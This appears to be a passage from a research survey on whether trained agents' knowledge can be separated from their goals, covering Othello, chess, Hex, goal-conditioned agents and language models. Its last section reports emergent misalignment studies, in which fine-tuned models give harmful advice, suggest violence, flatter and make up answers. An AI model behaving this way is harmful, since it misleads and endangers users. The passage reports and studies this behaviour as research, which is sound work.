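Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer like Othello-GPT and four designs that read a sequence step by step and carry a summary forward. Each network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time. They also fine-tuned the networks on more natural questions about the board, such as whether it holds more black or white discs. Each cell below gives the result for a network with no Othello training, then for one that had learned to predict moves.

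| Network | Same-board score | Different-board score | Accuracy on which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

The transformer's results are the strangest. Training it to predict moves did not change its same-board score and made it worse at telling boards apart, but raised its accuracy on the disc question by 20 percentage points. It gained a lot of reusable knowledge from Othello if judged by the last column, but none if judged by the first two.

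Vafa and colleagues argue that the measures agree. They combine the two scores into a ratio, the same-board score divided by one minus the different-board score, and report correlations of up to 0.97 between this ratio and performance on three questions about the board. They omit the signs of the correlations, but recalculating them from the published scores shows that networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the questions. Much of this pattern comes from the untrained RNN, whose nearly random labels gave it a ratio of about 23, while every other network's was below 5. The published scores therefore don't support using the ratio to predict transfer.

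The two kinds of task probably measure different things. When labels are random, two boards that differ by one disc can have labels as unrelated as those of any other pair. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to give such boards similar labels, which lowers its different-board score but is what it needs to count discs. A low different-board score is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks knowledge of the board. The transformer's same-board score is harder to explain this way, because two sequences of moves that reach the same position should get the same label however the network represents that position.

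Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by which moves are legal, since the original task required nothing more. They split the pairs of different boards by whether both boards had the same legal moves. The transformer's different-board score was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the rest, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often had errors but still allowed exactly the right set of moves.

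This is the closest thing in the Othello research to a value-shaped feature, although the networks were trained on prediction, not reward. They seem to keep the distinctions their training required and blur some of the others. This is consistent with the earlier success of probes. The best probe from Li and colleagues misread 1.7% of squares, or about one per board, so a probe can read nearly every square correctly and still rarely get a whole board right.

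However, boards with the same legal moves probably share more discs than boards with different legal moves, so almost any learner would confuse them more often. Running the same comparison on untrained networks would show how much of the difference comes from these shared discs, but Vafa and colleagues report it only for trained ones.

### Planets, and a reply

The same paper's best-known result is about physics. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They got a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A simple method that received the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

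Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that whether training on prediction produces knowledge useful for anything else depends heavily on the design of the network. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring positions are close together, and only partly succeeded. The researchers supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise in training. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

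When the network saw 100 past positions, linear probes could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (r² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it saw only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Both versions had the same objective, to predict the next position. The version that saw 100 positions did this better, even though it encoded Newton's force less clearly.

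Liu and colleagues used probes, so they have not shown that their network could apply the force to a new task. But their result makes failed transfer harder to interpret, because a network may lack reusable knowledge due to its objective, or due to the information in its inputs and how they were encoded.

### New goals under the rules of chess

The same board and rules allow many goals besides winning, and chess players have invented puzzles based on several of them. These goals differ in how much they draw on what a player learns by trying to win.

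In a *selfmate*, White has to force an unwilling Black to checkmate White. White still needs to control Black's replies, usually with checks and threats, and has to know exactly when a king has no escape. Nearly everything a network learned about attack and defence from ordinary chess would help.

In a *helpmate*, the two sides cooperate so that White checkmates Black in a set number of moves. Mating patterns still matter, but being a queen ahead is worth little. Black's best move may block its own king's last escape square, a move that a policy trained to win would hardly ever choose. The old value output would also be of little use, because it estimates the result when both sides are trying to win.

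Reaching a *target position* is even further from trying to win. Both sides cooperate to reach a given arrangement of pieces, perhaps in an exact number of moves. They need to work out how many moves each piece needs to get to its square and whether one has to wait for another to clear the way. A knight, for example, lands on a square of the opposite colour every time it moves, so it can never return to its starting square in an odd number of moves. Such facts are of some use to a player trying to win, but much less than knowing which pieces are under attack.

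The task furthest from winning is reconstructing a game's history. Suppose White's pawns are still on b2 and d2. They block both exits from c1, so the bishop that began there can never have moved. If c1 is now empty, Black must have captured the bishop there, and any dark-squared bishop White has must be a promoted pawn. These facts are reward-irrelevant because they don't affect who will win from here. They also make a better test than asking which knight began on b1, because the network can work them out from the current position. But reconstructing history involves answering questions rather than playing, so it tests whether a network can reuse its knowledge, not whether an agent can use it to pursue a new goal.

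Even winning as quickly as possible would be a new goal for some networks. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, using labels from Stockfish. They labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it would take. The largest network reached grandmaster level against human opponents online without any search, but these networks sometimes delayed winning in completely won positions. In one game, a smaller version could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five.

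Nothing in the model's training favored the shorter line to checkmate. The model may still have represented which line was shorter, but its outputs had no way to express the difference. Fine-tuning it to predict the number of moves to checkmate, and comparing it with a network trained from scratch on the same task, would help show whether the information was there.

### Why trying to lose is a weak test

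Losing is a poor choice of new goal for testing separability because, although it is the opposite of the old goal, it requires much of the same knowledge. A player who wants to lose a queen has to know which squares the opponent attacks, and a player who wants to be checkmated has to know how checkmates happen. Features for threats, material and king safety stay useful with their roles reversed, so a network that had learned only what it needed to win would still have a good start.

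If only one player is trying to lose, the task is almost trivial. The opponent is trying to win, so both players want the same result, and the losing player can choose whichever move the original network rates worst. Success would be no evidence that the agent's knowledge can be separated from its goals.

If both players want to lose, the new value is not just the old one with its sign reversed. Let z be the final result for White, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In ordinary chess, White chooses moves to make z as high as possible and Black chooses moves to make it as low as possible:

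V = max over White's moves, min over Black's moves, … of z

When both players want to lose, White wants −z to be high and Black wants it to be low:

W = max over White's moves, min over Black's moves, … of (−z)
  = −(min over White's moves, max over Black's moves, … of z)

Changing the sign of the old value to get −V reverses the result, but both players still choose their moves as if they wanted to win. In W, their choices are reversed too.

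Suppose it is Black's turn, and Black can either checkmate White at once or make a move that forces White to checkmate Black. In ordinary chess, Black checkmates White, so V = −1. If both players want to lose, Black makes the other move and White wins, which is now the bad result, so W = −1. Reversing the sign of V would give +1, a success for White. The position is good for Black under both goals because Black can choose either outcome.

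If the new task is to lose the game, a network trained to win could be badly misled by its position evaluations, even if the features used to compute them were still useful. Poor play at first followed by fast learning would fit a network whose features were shaped only by learning to predict who wins, as well as one whose knowledge is useful for many goals.

Losing chess, or antichess, is an even worse test. Players win by getting rid of all their pieces, captures are compulsory, and the king has no special status. The rules change along with the goal, so a chess model's failure could come from either change.

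### From Hex to misère Hex

Hex has a cleaner losing version called misère Hex, in which the board and the legal moves are the same but a player who connects their two sides loses. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) describes Ludii, a software system that specifies a game's equipment, starting position, legal moves and ending conditions separately. An experimenter can therefore use Ludii to change how a game ends without changing anything else.

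Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, used Ludii for the most direct experiment on a reversed goal. They trained one network on each of five sizes of ordinary Hex board and one on 11×11 misère Hex, each for 20 hours of AlphaZero-style self-play. They then had each ordinary Hex network play 300 games of misère Hex against the network trained on that game. Finally, they trained the ordinary Hex networks on misère Hex for 20 hours and tested them again. In one version they retrained the whole network as it was, and in another they first replaced the final layers before the policy and value outputs with untrained ones.

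| Board the network first trained on | Wins with no retraining | Wins after retraining the whole network | Wins after retraining with new final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 0% | 56.7% | 87.3% |
| 9×9 | 0% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| 11×11 | 0% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| 13×13 | 0% | 57.3% | 73.3% |
| 19×19 | 0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |

The zeros are unsurprising because these networks were still playing to connect their sides. When the goal stayed the same and only the board grew, transfer could work immediately. The 11×11 network won every game of ordinary Hex on a 13×13 board against a network trained on that size, though its opponent had had less training because training is slower on bigger boards.

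The last column is the most useful for judging separability. There, the 11×11 network had new final layers, so anything it kept from Hex had to be in the layers below, and it still won 93% of its games. This is good evidence that much of what a network learns below its final layers can be used for the opposite goal. It also partly answers the question left open about AlphaZero, at least for a small network on a small board.

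The transfer from Hex to misère Hex doesn't show that the knowledge is goal-general. To avoid making a connection, a player has to know what would make one, so features learned only because they help win at Hex should also help in misère Hex. The experiment with Diagonal Hex fits this explanation. Diagonal Hex keeps the goal of connecting two sides, but cells count as connected only if they are diagonal neighbours. A network trained on 11×11 Diagonal Hex and retrained on misère Hex won only 23% of its games, so training from scratch would have worked better. Reversing the goal harmed transfer much less than changing what counts as a connection did.

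Soemers and colleagues suggest that the trouble with Diagonal Hex may also be due to draws, which are common in some versions but never happen in ordinary Hex. Chance may also play a large part, because they trained only one network for each starting point. When they repeated the transfer from Diagonal to ordinary 11×11 Hex with an adjustment for network size, the win rate went from 6% to 42%, although the networks were already the same size and the adjustment should have changed nothing.

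The design also leaves the amount of training saved unknown. A network trained on 11×11 misère Hex and then on ordinary Hex won 45% of its games against one trained only on ordinary Hex. Perhaps it learned little of use from misère Hex, or perhaps 20 hours is enough for a network of this size to play 11×11 Hex about as well as it can, which would leave nothing for earlier training to add. Recording how many hours each network needed to reach a fixed standard would distinguish these explanations. The transferred networks also trained for 40 hours in total, while their opponents trained for 20, so the results show that practice at Hex helps with misère Hex, but not how it compares with the same time spent on misère Hex itself.

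### Chess960: the same goal from unfamiliar positions

A network may fail at a new goal only because it wasn't trained on the positions involved, as with the taxi networks trained only on efficient routes. Chess960 helps check for this because it keeps the goal of ordinary chess but shuffles the pieces on each player's back rank before the game.

Lomasov and colleagues used Chess960 to test their probes for human concepts in the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues. They collected 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The accuracy of their best method fell from 83.6% on ordinary positions to 72.4% on Chess960 positions for knight outposts, and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. They describe the drop as 10–20%, but for this method it was between 4 and 11 percentage points. They conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. The drop may be partly due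 to the probes, which, like the network, were trained only on ordinary positions.

Lomasov and colleagues also say that the network's play falls from grandmaster level to near amateur level in Chess960, but they did not measure this. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, measured the drop for a network of the same size that they trained to copy Stockfish's moves. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. Its rating was 115 points above one of those opponents at ordinary chess and 124 points below it at Chess960.

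On Lichess, though, where it played both people and programs, its rating was about the same in both games, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also lose their memorized openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish calculates in the same way wherever the pieces start. If so, the fall in the tournament is the better measure of what the network lost. That fall was sharp, although not a collapse, and it happened with no change of goal. The network's knowledge of the rules held up much better, with 99.4% of its moves legal in Chess960 compared with 99.9% in ordinary chess.

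They also tried Horde, a variant with a new goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network came last in the tournament. It had no information about the new goal and no training on Horde, so it may have captured pawns as Black only because it had learned to do so in ordinary chess. The starting position was also far less familiar than any in Chess960, where unfamiliar positions alone were enough to make a network play much worse. Since the goal and the position changed together, the failure can't be attributed to the goal.

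### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Most of these experiments either changed more than the goal or lacked a comparison that would show the effect of changing it. A fair test would keep the board, legal moves, input format and positions the same for both goals. For example, before testing a network on helpmates, experimenters should check how well it finds ordinary winning moves in the same positions. If it does badly at both, the positions are more likely to be the problem than the new goal.

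The old network and a fresh one should have the same design and the same amount of practice at the new task, with several training runs of each, given how much the Hex results varied. The most useful measure would be the practice saved:

saving = 1 − (examples the old network needs) / (examples a fresh network needs)

where both have to reach the same accuracy. One saving on its own would still be ambiguous, because any training on chess positions might make a network quicker to learn about chess. It would be better to compare two new tasks that a fresh network finds equally hard, one that depends on facts useful for winning and one that depends on reward-irrelevant facts.

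Suppose an untrained network needs 100,000 examples to learn to spot pinned pieces, and the same number to learn to tell whether Black captured the c1 bishop on its home square. If a network trained to win needs 20,000 for the pins and 90,000 for the bishop, it needs 80% fewer examples for the first task but only 10% fewer for the second, as we would expect if the goal of winning had shaped its features. If it needs 20,000 for each, its knowledge is much broader than its goal required. These numbers are invented, but the experiment would need only a trained chess network and positions that a program could label.

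AlphaZero's search uses rules that programmers supplied, and with enough time it could solve a short helpmate by trying every line, whatever the network knew. The experimenters should therefore test the network without search, or give the old and fresh networks the same small amount of search.

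## Agents trained to pursue many goals

Most of the networks described so far learned for a single purpose, and researchers then looked for signs that their knowledge could serve another. Researchers can instead study a goal-conditioned agent, which receives a goal as an input and acts to achieve it. If one agent can pursue many goals in the same world, its knowledge of that world must in some sense serve all of them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that if such an agent is capable enough, an observer can work out how its world behaves from its choices alone.

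### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states, which the agent can see in full. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

A simple goal is to reach one of a chosen set of states, or to take a particular action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a chain that the agent must achieve in order, and the length of the chain is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer a choice of chains. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

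The failure rate, δ, describes how competent the agent is. For every goal up to depth n,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

With δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If the goal is hard, it may still rarely succeed. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's design or training, except that it doesn't choose its actions at random.

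Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The guarantee gets tighter as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. It is weakest for rare events, because an imperfect agent may treat a one-in-a-thousand outcome as impossible and still meet the standard.

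### How either-or goals reveal a probability

Suppose a robot's world contains a worn switch that works half the time. The observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left now and succeed if the switch works at most k times in its next 25 presses, or turn right now and succeed if the switch works more than k times. The turn commits the robot to one of these bets but doesn't affect the switch. The goal has a depth of 51 because the turn, each press and each outcome count as one step each.

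With k = 11, turning left succeeds 34.5% of the time and turning right 65.5%. A robot with δ = 0.1 has to turn right, since turning left would give it little more than half the best possible chance. With k = 12 both turns are equally likely to succeed, and with k = 13 the robot has to turn left. As the observer raises k, the robot therefore switches from right to left at either 12 or 13. Dividing that value of k by the 25 presses gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

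In this case, the general bound on the error is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (50 × 0.9)), or about 0.105. The actual error is no more than 0.02. The bound is looser because it has to hold for every probability, depth and failure rate.

The robot never reports a probability, and the observer doesn't look inside it. But the observer has to know which goal the robot is pursuing and see what it does under several goals. This fits Taylor's argument that watching an agent pursue one goal can't separate its beliefs from its values.

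### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach its goal, but not how likely that is. Its choices would also be optimal in a world where every action had the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects, so its behaviour puts no limit on any single transition probability.

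To try out their method, the researchers generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in this world. The researchers then used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. These are the average errors:

| Depth setting for the test goals | Agents with 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
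|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 300 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The estimates were still fairly accurate for the more experienced agents. Deeper goals barely improved the estimates for the least experienced agents, presumably because most of the error was in the agents' own beliefs.

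However, each of these agents built an explicit model of the world from its random steps and used it to plan. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but not that learning to pursue many goals creates a model.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) comes closer to showing that. The agent controlled a simulated two-jointed arm and learned value estimates for four goals without building an explicit model. All four goals concerned only the position of the arm's fingertip. The researchers extracted a model of the arm from what the agent had learned and used it to train new policies, which were close to optimal on three tasks. Among agents with networks of different sizes, those that did better on their training goals had more accurate implicit models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. Larger networks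 may simply be better at both, but the result is good evidence that an agent can learn a model without anyone building one in.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover AlphaZero

AlphaZero's only goal is to win, and it has no input for giving it another. If someone offered it a choice between two bets about a switch or a knight, it would just go on trying to win, so the choice can't be put to it.

Chess also breaks the assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other. The procedure requires the agent to return to the same state repeatedly, but a player can't undo a capture or move a pawn backwards. In Hex, no position recurs within a game, because every move permanently fills a cell. Counting the start of a new game as another step could allow positions to recur, but only if the opponent was willing to play into them.

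The opponent is a further problem because it is part of AlphaZero's environment. AlphaZero's next position depends on the opponent's reply, so the transition probabilities describe the opponent as well as the rules. The theorem requires these probabilities to be fixed, but in self-play they change as the opponent improves along with AlphaZero. They would be fixed if the opponent stopped learning, but the recovered model would then mostly describe how that opponent plays, and the rest would be the rules of chess, which the programmers supplied.

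AlphaZero's network may still contain a great deal of general knowledge, but the theorem gives no reason to think so. The theorem assumes competence at many goals, and an agent can be perfect at one goal with a model that is only value-equivalent to the truth. AlphaZero's strong play therefore doesn't prove that it has a general model of its world.

### Weaker assumptions and uneven competence

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the whole state. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between turning left and right would achieve at least half the best possible chance on every bet without knowing anything about the switch.

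Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The observer can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If an action works with probability 0.2, a perfect agent would rather bet on seven failures in a row (a 21% chance) than on one success, but would choose one success over eight failures in a row (17%). From those two choices, the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.188 and 0.203.

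The result for partly hidden worlds is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, and that an agent moving at random will eventually pass through the right ones. Only the first choice takes skill, and it depends solely on the odds. The agent can achieve its goal without realizing it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. So what an agent must know under the theorem depends on what its goals refer to.

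Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether agents with a uniform failure rate exist. They study agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal, not on past events. They prove that, for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent of this kind will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small weaknesses can compound. For example, an agent that is 1% worse than the best at a step it must repeat 69 times has half the best possible chance of success.

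This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, whose bound holds at any fixed depth. But they point out that even an agent that often fails must have a very accurate model if its failure rate stays the same at great enough depths. Among the agents that Lu and colleagues study, only perfect ones can keep the same failure rate at every depth.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They test the agent only on goals whose best possible chance of success depends on the transition in question. If it passes with a failure rate δ below one half, the error is at most

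1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where m is the number of attempts at the transition. For 25 attempts, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, this is about 0.055, roughly half the earlier bound. However, the second term doesn't shrink with more attempts, so for very deep goals the earlier bound is better. The test also needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions pass. It is a way to audit an agent in a world that the auditor already understands.

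Lu and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can't identify the dynamics for goals at which the agent does badly. One can construct a false world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. The agent might have a wrong model, or it might have a good model and plan poorly.

They illustrate this with a maze of 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, it often got stuck in loops. But the agents' knowledge was patchy in these experiments because they had learned from a limited number of random steps, so the gaps don't show that goals shape what an agent learns.

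### Agents that learn before they have a reward

Other researchers have tried to build agents that explore first and receive a reward later. Many of these agents use successor features, which are predictions of what the agent will encounter if it behaves in a certain way. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) traces the idea to Dayan in 1993 and to Barreto and colleagues, who in 2017 turned it into a method for transfer between tasks.

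The designer first chooses some features φ of the agent's situation. For a given policy, the agent learns

ψ(s, a) = average of [φ(now) + γφ(one step later) + γ²φ(two steps later) + …]

starting from state s and action a, where γ is the discount on later steps. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ · w, the value of the policy is ψ(s, a) · w. A new reward of this kind needs only new weights.

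In the room with the charger and the lamp, let the two features be whether the robot is at the charger and whether the lamp is red. If the robot starts at the charger with the lamp red and presses the switch forever, its successor features with γ = 0.9 are 10 for the charger and about 5.3 for the red lamp. Those two numbers are enough to calculate the value of this behaviour for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. But a reward for being at the charger *while* the lamp is red isn't such a sum, so the behaviour's value for that reward can't be calculated from them.

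Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need to choose features by hand. Their forward–backward representation consists of two learned functions, F and B, each of which outputs a list of d numbers. A third list, z, describes a task. The agent learns F and B so that

F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′)

approximates how much time it will spend taking action a′ in state s′, if it starts with action a in state s and then pursues task z. (Later visits count for less, and the prediction is relative to how common that state and action were in training.) Roughly, F describes where the agent is heading and B describes how to reach each place.

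In the first phase the agent receives no reward. It explores, or uses a record of earlier exploration, and practises on randomly chosen values of z. For each z, its policy is to take the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. The reward enters afterwards, in a single calculation:

z_R = average of [r(s, a) · B(s, a)]

The agent then follows its policy for z_R without planning or further training. If F and B are exact, this policy is optimal for the reward r, because F(s, a, z_R) · z_R is then the true value of each action.

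Setting z to the B of a place sends the agent there, and subtracting a multiple of another place's B from z makes the agent avoid that other place. Touati and Ollivier trained agents in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in Ms. Pac-Man, then set z this way, and the agents reached their targets while avoiding the forbidden areas. On plain goal-reaching with the robot arm and in Ms. Pac-Man, the best forward–backward agents did about as well as agents trained specifically to reach goals.

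### What a limited dimension leaves out

Because z has only d numbers, it can't hold every detail of every reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least one dimension for every combination of state and action. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Even the small rook ending has 28,056 positions with Black to move, whereas Touati and Ollivier managed navigation in Ms. Pac-Man with about 100 dimensions. This loss of accuracy is a concrete form of the disadvantage that Millidge expected in an agent that keeps every goal open.

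If a reward is uncorrelated with B, the formula for z_R gives zero, and the agent treats it as no reward. Touati and Ollivier expected a small d to favour rewards that vary smoothly over long distances, because long-range patterns account for most of what F and B have to predict. In a maze, the agent often stopped right next to its goal when d was 25, and its map of values was much sharper when d was 75. Such blurring would probably do more harm in chess, where a piece one square out of place can lose the game.

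Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asked which features an agent should learn if it doesn't know its future tasks. The answer was the same whether the task was to reach a random state, collect random rewards spread over every state, or collect a few scattered rewards. The agent should favour long-range features if it cares about the distant future and short-range ones if it cares mainly about the next few steps. If the agent stays close to a reference policy, as the proof assumes, there seems to be a sensible default for unknown goals, but it depends on how far ahead those goals extend.

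*Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) adds a condition on the dynamics, so the right choice of features can depend on the world as well as the reward. An agent can calculate its successor features from a few features of its current situation only if each step of the world turns those features into combinations of one another. A feature that marks a single location doesn't meet this condition, because its effects spread to everywhere from which the agent could reach that location.

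Even an exact representation would not cover every goal. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) considers objectives that aren't ordinary sums of rewards. Some of these require a policy that chooses evenly between actions, which the original method may fail to find because it always picks the highest-valued action.

### Is the generality built in?

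Someone who doubts that knowledge can be separated from goals could accept all of these results. Richens and colleagues start with an agent that is already competent at an enormous range of goals, including goals about every state and every action. Every fact about how the agent's world works matters to at least one of those goals, so the agent would have to learn all of these facts even if it learned only what its goals required.

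Richens and colleagues reply, in effect, that their proof needs far fewer goals than the definition allows. A small family of goals is enough to reveal each transition, and they suggest that learning some set of simple tasks could, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge for any task. This counts in favour of the theorem, since the agent could then pursue goals well beyond the ones it had learned. But each family of goals is about the transition it reveals, so the goals used in the proof would have to cover every combination of state, action and next state. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such combinations.

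Forward–backward agents learn without a reward, but the objection still seems to apply to them because they practise on random tasks throughout training, and each z stands for some reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method "pseudo reward-free" because it needs these task descriptions during training. The designers may also decide in advance which facts a reward can depend on. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier made B depend only on the player's position. Their agent could later handle any reward based on that position, but not one based on where the monsters were.

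The robot arm is harder to dismiss because the agent trained on only four goals. But the fingertip's position depends on the angles of both joints, so even one goal of this kind would give the agent a reason to learn how the whole arm moves. As with a chessboard, almost everything about the arm is relevant to the goal.

Still, these agents are working examples of goal-swapping, at least in small worlds, and no experiment on AlphaZero provides one. They don't show how much an agent learns beyond its goals. To find out, experimenters would have to hold back facts as well as goals. In the lamp room, they could train the robot only on where to stand and then ask it to turn the lamp green.

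### Knowledge that only an observer can extract

An agent could consist entirely of a huge table that lists the best action for each combination of goal and history. The theorem applies to this agent, so an observer could recover the transition probabilities from the table. But every entry is tied to a goal, and no part of the table describes the world independently of goals. If the agent were given a goal that wasn't in the table, it would have no basis for choosing an action. The observer could extract a model from the table and use it to plan for the new goal, but then the observer would be reusing the knowledge, not the agent.

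Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one. Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term is ambiguous and that even an ordinary policy can be viewed as containing a model implicitly. For separability, it matters more whether the agent itself can apply the encoded information to a new goal.

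Forward–backward agents can do this, but their knowledge is only partly separate from their tasks. B is the same for every task, but F varies because it predicts where the agent will go while pursuing a particular z. The policy also depends on F, so during training a change in either one changes what the other should learn. Zheng and colleagues found that this can stop the method from converging on the right answer even in a world with three states and three actions.

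Their remedy is to remove z from F, so that F predicts only what happens under one fixed way of behaving. The agent then improves on that behaviour once for each new reward. This separates knowledge from goals more cleanly, and in the three-state world the method converged almost exactly. In principle it should make the agent weaker, because some rewards call for behaviour more than one improvement away. But it scored higher than the original in 8 of 10 sets of simulated control tasks, although several of the differences were small.

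A change in the world could distinguish an agent with shared knowledge from one that works like the table. Suppose an agent can pursue many goals in a building, and someone locks a door. The agent discovers this while pursuing one goal, then receives another whose usual route passes through the same door. If the agent uses the same knowledge for both goals, it should take a different route straight away. If it has a separate solution for each goal, it will probably walk up to the locked door again.

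## Language models that acquire knowledge before goals

Language models learn about the world before anyone trains them towards a goal. In the first stage, called pretraining, a developer trains a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Later training shapes how the model uses that knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a grader, usually automatic, scores them.

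Because language models acquire knowledge before goals, researchers can change the later training and check whether the earlier knowledge remains, which they can't do with AlphaZero. Much of that knowledge is also irrelevant to the new training. For example, a model learning to write computer code doesn't need most of what it knows about history or medicine.

### Emergent misalignment and test scores

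In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with other narrow training data, including bad medical advice. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the insecure-code training on 12 open-source models and found the effect consistently in only two.

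Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured both how much such training changes a model's behaviour and how much it harms the model's abilities. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, which included insecure code, wrong legal advice and flattery. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same questions with good answers. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning, and calculated

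shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now behaves badly every time. The measure of ability is the average change in scores on three tests, which cover multiple-choice science, mathematical word problems and following instructions.

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in test scores (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
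| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | +0.2 |

The models lost an average of 1.4 points, while the controls gained 0.1. The last two models in the table barely changed their behaviour, so it means little that they kept their abilities. Without them, the average loss is 1.9 points, which is still small next to the change in behaviour.

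One of the datasets taught models to make things up, and many of its examples were about science. Six of the eight models learned this well. On questions about subjects missing from the training data, their shifts towards made-up answers ranged from 0.48 to almost 1, though only 23 such questions were left. Yet the average score on multiple-choice science questions fell by just 0.2 points, so it seems a model can learn to give false answers in conversation and still pick the right one from a list.

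Training on wrong answers to mathematical problems cut the score on word problems by 22.6 points, but the science score by only 0.3. The mathematics result is hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers will fail the test whether or not it could still work out the right ones. Domingues and colleagues measured bad behaviour only in coherent answers, and the fine-tuning made every model less coherent, by 27 points for Qwen3-8B. So the training did some damage that the three test scores don't show.

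### How much knowledge survives reinforcement learning

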